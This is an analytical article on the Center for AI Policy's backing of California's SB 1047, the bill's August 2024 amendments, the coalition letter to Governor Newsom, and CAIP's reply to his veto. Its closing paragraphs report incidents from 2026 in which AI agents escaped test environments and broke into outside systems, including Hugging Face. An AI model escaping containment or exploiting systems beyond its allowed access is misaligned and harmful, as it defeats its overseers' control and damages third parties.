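# The Center for AI Policy's Support for California's SB 1047 and Its Response to the Veto

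## The Center for AI Policy and the California bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that lobbied the US Congress for safety laws on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2024 it also supported a state bill, California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for disasters and guard against them. CAIP organised a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and CAIP condemned the veto the next day.

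CAIP is easy to confuse with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a separate nonprofit in San Francisco. CAIS's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, was one of SB 1047's three sponsors, but CAIP was not. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. The legislator who carries the bill, here State Senator Scott Wiener, is its author.

### A lobby aimed at Congress

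Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023, according to a 2025 fundraising appeal by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. Most of them left soon after the group made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director and continued to draft bills while running the organisation. The staff averaged about six people and never exceeded ten.

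CAIP was a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" groups. These groups can lobby for particular bills without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, and they can back candidates as long as electioneering is not their main activity, but their donors cannot deduct gifts from their taxes. CAIP endorsed about a dozen federal bills and two candidates for Congress.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) described the kinds of donors it had but withheld most of their names. Its money came mainly from individuals, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. Its seed funding came through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. CAIP refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware, "to maintain our independence". Outsiders had little way to verify this because there was no public donor list. CAIP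 ran out of money in 2025 and stopped most of its work.

Green-Lowe argued for focusing on Congress rather than the states because only Congress is both strong enough to override companies worth billions and able to make decisions that last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and federal law can displace a state law. Green-Lowe made this argument after the SB 1047 veto, so it is not direct evidence of what CAIP thought in 2024, but it closely fits the group's work that year. On this reasoning, a California statute was worth having but less important than federal legislation.

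### The federal law CAIP wanted

By then CAIP had written model legislation, a template from which congressional offices could take all or part. It posted the text on 11 March 2024, on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), and announced it to the press on 9 April. No member of Congress had agreed to introduce it.

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) listed the bill's main parts: a new federal agency, risk levels for AI systems, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave the fullest public explanation of how the bill would work in *RTFB*, which goes through it section by section and quotes its definitions.

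The new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have sorted AI systems by level of concern. It would have started with training compute, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to train a model. Below 10^24 operations, a system was of low concern and its developer had no obligations. At 10^24 or above, it was of medium concern by default, and the developer had to register the training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. A system was of high concern if it reached that score, had even one capability that could pose a major security risk, or was at or very near the frontier of AI development.

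High-concern systems needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit was specific; a deployment permit, for instance, covered one final version of a model and one set of users, and a substantial change to either required a new application. Panels of three randomly chosen officials were to decide within 60 days and could require outside audits, limits on computing or liability insurance. Makers of products such as weather forecasting tools and self-driving cars could use a fast-track form of under two pages. The agency had a year to define a still higher level, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to write the deployment rules.

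Developers faced strict liability, meaning that an injured party did not have to prove fault, and both the government and private parties could sue. Training a system after the agency had refused a permit was a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and, during it, seize model weights or halt all frontier development.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz viewed it much more favorably and thought most of its core ideas belonged in any sane regime, but he had a complaint that overlaps with Duffield's. The draft listed factors for officials to score, including the applicant's reputation, and let the agency decide what score was high enough. A company could therefore meet every written requirement and still not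 know whether it would get a permit, and an administration could have used that discretion against a developer it disliked. Mowshowitz also thought the 10^24 threshold was too low.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

SB 1047 changed several times on its way through the Legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gives the clearest official account of how the bill would work, based on the version of 18 June. Amendments in August removed the new state regulator, softened the legal standard for developers and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but left the order of duties much the same.

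The bill's duties applied to "covered models". The June version defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also included new models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that the final bill set the threshold for modifying a model at $10 million. The committee described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

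The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. A final clause covered other harms of comparable severity.

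Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown duty covered the training run, the model itself and any copies the developer still controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded, a point the committee made to reassure the open-source community. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, review it every year and give a copy to the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that the August amendments removed.

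Before releasing a finished model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and ensure as far as reasonably possible that people could trace the model's actions to that model. Under the June text, the developer also needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor starting in 2028. It could not release the model or use it commercially if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

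The bill would have required developers to certify their compliance every year after releasing a model and to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have barred companies from preventing employees from taking evidence of violations to the state Attorney General, or retaliating against them for doing so. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and keep the records for seven years.

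The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. The state could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. It could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but it preserved their rights under existing law.

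### How far apart the two bills were

The two texts overlapped a good deal. Both had whistleblower protection, checks on who was using large amounts of computing power, and joint liability to stop companies from using affiliates or partners to avoid liability. They differed on who was covered, who gave permission, and who enforced the rules.

| | CAIP's model bill (April 2024) | SB 1047 (June 2024) |
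|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Registration and monthly tests from 10^24 operations; permits for systems with dangerous capabilities or near the frontier | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost |
| Approval before training or release | A government permit at each of four stages | No government permit; a private auditor's certificate before release from 2028 |
| Who enforces | A federal agency with power to refuse permits, plus prosecutors and private lawsuits | The Attorney General, through the civil courts |

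The compute thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, but the more important difference is who decides whether training can start. CAIP's bill required a frontier developer to get a government panel's approval first, while SB 1047 left the judgement to the developer and let the state challenge it afterwards in court. Even the early, stricter drafts of SB 1047 left the decision to the developer. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reviewed in April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out and an unreasonable risk remained, it had to hold off training. The Frontier Model Division would have collected the certificates and advised the Attorney General, but could not have blocked a model itself. The Assembly committee wrote that the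 bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", whereas licensing was central to what CAIP had asked Congress for five months before its letter to Newsom.

CAIP's later writing helps explain why it would support a bill that did much less than it wanted. In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP described the revised version of its federal bill, which relied more on private auditors, as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival. It also told congressional offices that "every step toward these policies is a step in the right direction" and offered to help with compromise bills. The passage is not about California, but it suggests that CAIP would gladly accept a partial measure without thinking it sufficient, and SB 1047 was a partial measure by that standard.

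### From introduction to veto, and CAIP's arrival

Wiener had introduced the idea in September 2023 with SB 294, a bill that only declared an intention to legislate, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 1047 followed five months later. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records the Senate committee votes from spring 2024, and Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records the roll call from the Assembly's privacy committee, where all three Republicans declined to vote.

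| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | |
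| 28 August | Full Assembly passes it | 49–15 or 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–9 or 30–9 |
| 3 September | CAIP publishes its letter to Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The Assembly committee's analysis confirms the Senate's 32–1 vote in May. Sources differ on the late August totals. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, gives the Assembly total as 49–15, and the office's release on the final Senate vote gives 29–9. Wikipedia lists 48–16 and 30–9. Legislators adding or switching votes after the first count would explain differences this small, and the bill passed under either set of totals.

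CAIP's earliest known statement of support for SB 1047 is its letter *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), published on 3 September 2024, five days after the Legislature finished work on the bill. When the two committees summarised the bill's backers in April and June, they named the three sponsors (the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice) but not CAIP. This is weak evidence that CAIP had not yet endorsed the bill, because the summaries gave only an example or a general description of the other supporters.

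CAIP's own output also suggests that it was focused on federal policy. In the spring it was promoting its federal bill. On 24 July, three weeks before SB 1047's most important amendments, it published *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which was addressed to Congress and covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. CAIP may have favoured the California bill all along, since a group that wanted federal permits would have had little reason to object to the Frontier Model Division, but this is a guess based on its other positions. The only version of SB 1047 that CAIP is known to have endorsed is the amended one on Newsom's desk.

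## What CAIP backed: the amended bill and the letter to Newsom

By the time CAIP wrote to Newsom, SB 1047 was milder than the version the Assembly's privacy committee had approved in June. On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with a package of amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to critics, and a few smaller changes followed a week later. Comparing the final text with the 3 July version, the last before the package, shows what CAIP was asking the governor to sign.

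### The August amendments

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, had a large part in the changes. It had told the committee's chair that it would support the bill if the Legislature amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic wanted to end civil penalties for violations that led to no harm or imminent risk, abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury and other criminal penalties, and drop the identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Wiener agreed to the first three, but the customer checks stayed in the bill.

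The July version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly lied risked prosecution. The amended bill still required a signature but called the document a "statement of compliance" and removed the perjury penalty. The final text sets no separate civil penalty for a developer's false statement, so Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) was not quite right to describe the change as civil penalties replacing criminal ones for false statements. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* pointed instead to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the CAIS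 Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, so his overview gives a sponsor's reading of the changes.

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They kept a supervisory board and expanded it from five members to nine.

Losing the division weakened the state's specialist oversight, but the same amendments required more public disclosure. Developers had to publish their safety and security protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, instead of sending them to the division as the July version required. The final text also moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

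The amendments also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The July version defined reasonable assurance only by specifying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This shifted the emphasis from confidence in the model to the company's conduct.

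The final text listed four factors for judging reasonable care, including whether the developer followed its own protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company could therefore have defended a weak protocol by pointing to equally weak ones at similar developers, though the bill made none of the factors conclusive. The bill also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, no matter how careful the developer had been.

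For companies that modify other people's models, the main change in the amended bill was an exemption for fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. The July version had put the full duties of a developer on anyone whose fine-tuning passed the computing threshold, whatever the cost. The state agency could revise the computing threshold from 2027 but could not change the dollar figure, which rose only with inflation.

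Some smaller changes also favored the industry. Wiener dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. Developers now had to record their specific tests before release, rather than name them before training began.

### When the state could still sue

The last big amendment narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, and news accounts differed on how far. Fortune (2024) reported on 28 August that the Attorney General could sue companies that did not comply, while other coverage that month gave the impression that the state would have to wait for a catastrophe. The final text supports Fortune's account: the Attorney General "may bring a civil action for a violation of this chapter", with no mention of harm. The amendments instead reduced the money the state could win.

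Suppose a developer spends $120 million on computing power to train a covered model in 2026. The developer's protocol promises tests for dangerous capabilities, but the developer skips them and releases the model, and nothing goes wrong.

| | Version of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Attorney General sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty | Up to $12 million (10% of computing cost); up to $36 million for a later violation | None, unless the lapse itself poses an imminent risk to public safety |
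| Court order | None without harm or imminent risk | Possible, if the state shows a threat of irreparable injury |
| Officer who knowingly certifies that the tests took place | Could face a perjury charge | Existing law on false documents applies |

The row on court orders does not fit the usual description of the amendments as a simple weakening. Under the July version, the state could fine a careless company but could not get a court order against it until its model had hurt someone or was about to. The final text removed that condition for court orders but added a similar one for fines. Calvin wrote that this brought the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and that this bar was "high but reachable".

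In the example, a judge might order the company to run its tests if the state had evidence that the model was dangerous, but the state would probably lack that evidence because the company had not run the tests. The state could still ask the court to declare that the company had broken the law and to award the state its legal costs, but that is a weak deterrent compared with a $12 million fine.

An outside auditor was still supposed to find the missing tests, and the company would have had to publish the auditor's report. If the model later caused harm, the company could have faced the fine of up to 10%, and the skipped tests would have counted against it when a court decided whether it had taken reasonable care.

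Anthropic's response to the amended bill was lukewarm but favourable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, weighed the bill's pros and cons in a letter and concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance and that companies could manage the burden of complying. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the benefits he listed included the duty to develop safety protocols and be honest with the public about them.

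CAIP made no known public comment on the amendments in August, but its later actions show that it still supported the bill after the cuts. It asked Newsom to sign the amended version, and after the veto, *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* urged him to help legislators pass "similar measures" in the next session.

The amendments, however, had removed measures that CAIP's own federal bill included in much stronger form: a specialist regulator, criminal penalties, and consequences for developers before a disaster occurred. CAIP may have seen the amendments as concessions its opponents had already won, and therefore as another reason for Newsom to sign. Many supporters of a weakened bill would reason this way, but there is no direct evidence that CAIP did.

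### The letter and its borrowed phrase

CAIP organised the letter of 3 September with four other groups: Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation; the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation; the Incarcerated Nation Network, which works with people who have been in prison; and Accountable Tech, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies. None of them works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, so the letter showed Newsom that the bill had support beyond the AI safety community, which was presumably part of their value as partners.

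According to the Center for AI Policy's summary, the letter to Newsom described SB 1047 as a "remarkably light-touch piece of legislation". The phrase came from *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which the four professors had sent to Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature on 7 August. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are computer scientists, and Bengio and Hinton have won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

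The professors were describing the bill eight days before the amendments, when it still had the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and fines for violations that had caused no harm. If the bill was light-touch then, it was more so by the time CAIP repeated the phrase. The professors also qualified the description, calling the bill light "relative to the scale of risks we are facing", and in the same passage they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

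The professors considered the bill light-touch because it had no licensing regime, did not make companies get permission before training or releasing a model, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not hold them strictly liable for a catastrophe. CAIP was therefore recommending SB 1047 to Newsom partly because it lacked what CAIP had asked Congress to enact in April. These positions are consistent, since an advocate can want a strong law and still truthfully call a weaker one weak. But the "light-touch" argument was aimed at a governor worried about overregulation, so it is poor evidence of how much regulation CAIP thought AI needed.

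### Was it too early to regulate?

CAIP listed this among the objections that the letter answered. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had made the case in detail in a letter to Wiener, also dated 7 August and posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren supported AI regulation in principle and liked the bill's whistleblower protections, but objected that the bill required companies to assess dangers that nobody yet knew how to measure. She argued that there were no standardised tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the official guidance companies would have to rely on did not exist either. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of harms the bill did not address, such as discrimination and misinformation.

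House Science Committee Democrats made a similar argument to the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

Lofgren overstated the bill when she wrote that companies would have to "adhere" to voluntary guidance, but both the July and final versions only required them to *consider* it. After the change to a reasonable care standard, a court would also not normally blame a company for failing to use a test that no one had invented.

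The amendments did not resolve the deeper complaint. A developer still had to decide whether its model posed an "unreasonable risk", and without agreed tests, two honest companies could reach opposite answers about similar models. CAIP's summary gives no reasons on this point, but the professors did. They accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain and argued that this called for testing and precautions, since some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". Both sides therefore agreed that the science was immature but disagreed about whether the law should wait for it, a question the text of the bill cannot settle.

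### Startups and the $100 million line

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the best-known attack on the bill, the *Fortune* commentary *‘The Godmother of AI’ says…* (Li, 2024). She argued that the bill would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and "little tech". CAIP replied that it targeted companies spending more than $100 million on training a model, not small startups.

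CAIP was right about direct duties, and the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in the statute even if the state revised the computing threshold. Li conceded that academic models fell below the cost threshold but worried that public investment could eventually bring them above it.

The reply left out one way a company could be covered by the bill. A company would also have become a developer if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model at a cost of over $10 million and used enough computing power to meet the bill's threshold. That dollar amount is a tenth of the figure CAIP gave, although most people would not call a business that can spend $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning a small startup.

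The threshold is a much weaker answer to the indirect version of the objection. Lofgren pointed out that small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies release them. If the bill made those bigger companies more cautious, startups would suffer even if its requirements didn't apply to them. Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently done with some advanced models in Europe. The professors had a good answer to the first possibility, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. They thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon California. But the Meta example shows that a company can withhold a product without leaving a market.

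### The kill switch

Li and Lofgren objected to the requirement to build in a full shutdown capability, which critics called a "kill switch". Li feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone could delete it. Lofgren doubted that any entrepreneur would base a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". CAIP replied that the requirement would not significantly hinder operations or deter people from using open-source technology.

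The bill's final text supports what CAIP said about downloaded models. It limits the shutdown duty to training and to models and copies that the developer controls, so the duty does not cover copies that other people download and run on their own machines.

However, the critics' reading was more reasonable than it looks now. The July definition, which was current when Li and Lofgren wrote, applied the words about control only to copies and modified versions, and listed the covered model itself without that limit. Supporters could reasonably answer that a downloaded copy counted as a copy, and TIME reported that the duty ended once a model left its developer's control. But the July wording left room for the critics' reading, and the later wording did not. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted the change among the amendments reflecting open-source concerns. CAIP was therefore defending a clearer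 clause than the one its opponents had attacked.

Lofgren's example of the entrepreneur is stronger when the product depends on a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Even then, the bill would have changed little, because a company hosting a model can already switch it off. The bill would also have required the company to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down.

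The bill included a second shutdown duty, which its defenders usually did not mention. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off computing resources when a customer was using enough of them to train a covered model, whether the customer was training models or running them. A customer of that size running an open model on rented machines could in principle have lost access. Few customers buy computing power on that scale, so this weakens CAIP's general claim only slightly, but it means that whether a model could be shut down did not depend only on the original developer's control of it.

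### Open models and misuse by others

The hardest objection for CAIP to answer was about liability for misuse. Li wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable for what others did with a model, although no developer can predict every use. A coalition letter asking for a veto, posted by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. The coalition compared holding the developer liable in that case to holding an engine maker "automatically liable" for a dangerous car that someone else built around the engine.

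Under the bill, a developer would be liable only if the state showed a violation, which would usually mean a failure to take reasonable care, and the model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. To explain the second condition, Calvin said the original developer would not be responsible if a malicious actor could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, countered Li by noting that developers did not have to foresee every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of disasters.

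The amendments even seem to have left a gap that favours developers. The final definition of a modified copy includes versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, it leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, which a criminal would be more likely to use to remove a model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the state could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm.

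But the bill would have made it harder to release some models openly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop others from removing the safeguards. The developer's protocol had to cover the risk of such modifications, and the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm. If only safeguards kept a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights, even with the $100 million threshold and the limits on the kill switch.

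Lofgren came close to the real disagreement when she allowed that the dangers of openly releasing some models might justify the precaution but found that current evidence pointed the other way. She cited a July 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open models for now and recommended monitoring them instead. CAIP's federal bill included permits for possessing model weights, which suggests that the group would have accepted restrictions on the most dangerous open models. CAIP made an easier argument to Newsom, that SB 1047 would do the open-source community little harm. That was true of nearly every open model in 2024, but the bill was written for more capable models that did not exist yet.

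## CAIP's case against the veto

Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated the wrong things on too little evidence. This had little to do with the objections CAIP's letter had answered. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention open models, startups or the shutdown requirement. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

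### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. It used the cost and computing power of training to decide which models to cover, and he suggested that the state should perhaps look at a system's actual risks instead. He argued that a small, specialised model might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law aimed only at the largest could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

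He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one doing something dangerous.

Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of where AI capabilities and their risks are heading. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill, and two other academics would help lead that work, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

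The objection about small models had some basis in the bill's text, since the $100 million threshold was written into it and covering a cheap but dangerous model would have required a new law. Still, it is an odd reason for a veto, which left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards.

The veto's point about use is weaker. The bill addressed critical harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know at release what everyone will do with it. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to act while companies are developing such systems, because it cannot enforce limits on their use afterwards.

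### What CAIP answered and what it left alone

In its statement of 30 September, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not answer the objections about model size, how models are used, or false security. It mentioned the $100 million threshold only as a point in the bill's favour. CAIP's own federal bill offered a possible answer to the size objection, because it sorted models partly by what they could do in tests. But that bill was far stricter, and CAIP praised SB 1047 in the same statement as "remarkably light-touch".

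Of Newsom's objections, CAIP came closest to answering the one about evidence. Green-Lowe said the bill "resulted from extensive collaboration with industry stakeholders and technologists" and had already gone through several rounds of amendments. The statement also named Hinton, Bengio and Russell as supporters. This suggests that the drafting was careful and serious scientists thought the bill sensible, but it is not the analysis Newsom wanted.

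Wiener did not supply one either. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and pointed to the AI experts who had helped write it. He made a better complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

CAIP mainly argued that the matter was urgent, which Newsom had already conceded. "We cannot afford to wait until we face a crisis to act," Green-Lowe said. Newsom had written a day earlier that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". CAIP's charge that the veto ignored the need for "proactive measures" is therefore unfair to Newsom's veto message, which called for safety protocols, guardrails and enforceable consequences. The charge is fairer as a description of the result, since the bill he rejected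 contained versions of all three.

Green-Lowe ended by calling the veto "a missed opportunity to lead on this critical issue". Wiener had made the same criticism the day before, calling it a "missed opportunity for California to once again lead". The phrase is common, so CAIP may not have borrowed it from him.

### The 77% figure

CAIP said, without citing a source, that 77% of Californians supported SB 1047. The number comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll of 800 likely voters conducted from 18 to 22 May. The American Prospect reported that the CAIS Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, had commissioned the poll.

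The pollsters described a proposal that would require companies building the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. This description fairly summarizes the bill's purpose, but it includes no costs or opposing arguments, and voters heard it three months before the August amendments.

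A rival poll's wording was biased the other way, against SB 1047. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition among 1,005 likely voters in August. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, first told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then said that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies away. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the result, at first without publishing the questions. Wiener told The American Prospect that the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

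Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov survey from September, found 78% support, but its wording was nearly identical to that of the May poll, so it is a poor check on the earlier result. The better check is another September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI favours regulation, but it wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols and audits and create a new state board. They also read the case for the bill and the case against it, which was that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry.

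| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not given |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The joint poll is the best evidence of opinion on the bill Newsom vetoed. Support fell to 54% when AIPI asked voters which side's arguments they agreed with more, and to 48% when it also told them which public figures stood on each side, though supporters still outnumbered opponents both times. CAIP was right that most voters liked the bill after hearing it described, but it overstated how many did and presented a sponsor's poll of likely voters as the view of "Californians".

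### Was it the only bill on catastrophic risk?

CAIP said that advocates for AI safety considered SB 1047 the only bill on Newsom's desk that "meaningfully addressed catastrophic risks". Newsom signed 17 AI bills that month, by his office's count. Most dealt with narrower problems such as sexual deepfakes, election ads, actors' digital likenesses and health insurers' use of AI. Two regulated AI developers, one requiring them to disclose their training data and the other requiring them to label what their systems generate, but neither addressed catastrophic risks.

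The exception is SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. Newsom said these included threats that could lead to "mass casualty events". The office was already working with AI companies on risks to the energy system, and Newsom told it to study water next, then communications.

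SB 896 requires a state agency to study the danger but places no requirements on the companies that build the models. If "meaningfully" means requiring developers to address catastrophic risk, CAIP's claim is correct. But in the same statement, CAIP also wrongly accused Newsom of "ignoring catastrophic risks".

### o1-preview and the next year's models

Green-Lowe said that OpenAI "admits that it cannot rule out the possibility" that o1-preview, its newest model, could cause catastrophic harm. This was a loose reading of the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in September 2024. OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk on a scale from low to critical. It found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but said that it did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes laboratory skills. OpenAI judged the model safe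 to release, a much more reassuring conclusion than CAIP's summary suggested.

The claim better fits Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold for help with biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" risk in biology. By the developers' own ratings, Green-Lowe was right when he forecast that "by next year, the cutting-edge models will be even more dangerous".

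Precautionary ratings do not show that anyone could do more harm in practice, and the best direct test for 2025 found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size cannot rule out a small effect, and it did not test trained biologists. But the result counts against the most alarming reading of Green-Lowe's forecast, that the 2025 models would let amateurs make weapons.

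The evidence from computer security is much stronger, though it comes a year later than the forecast. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for both.

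Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reported "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

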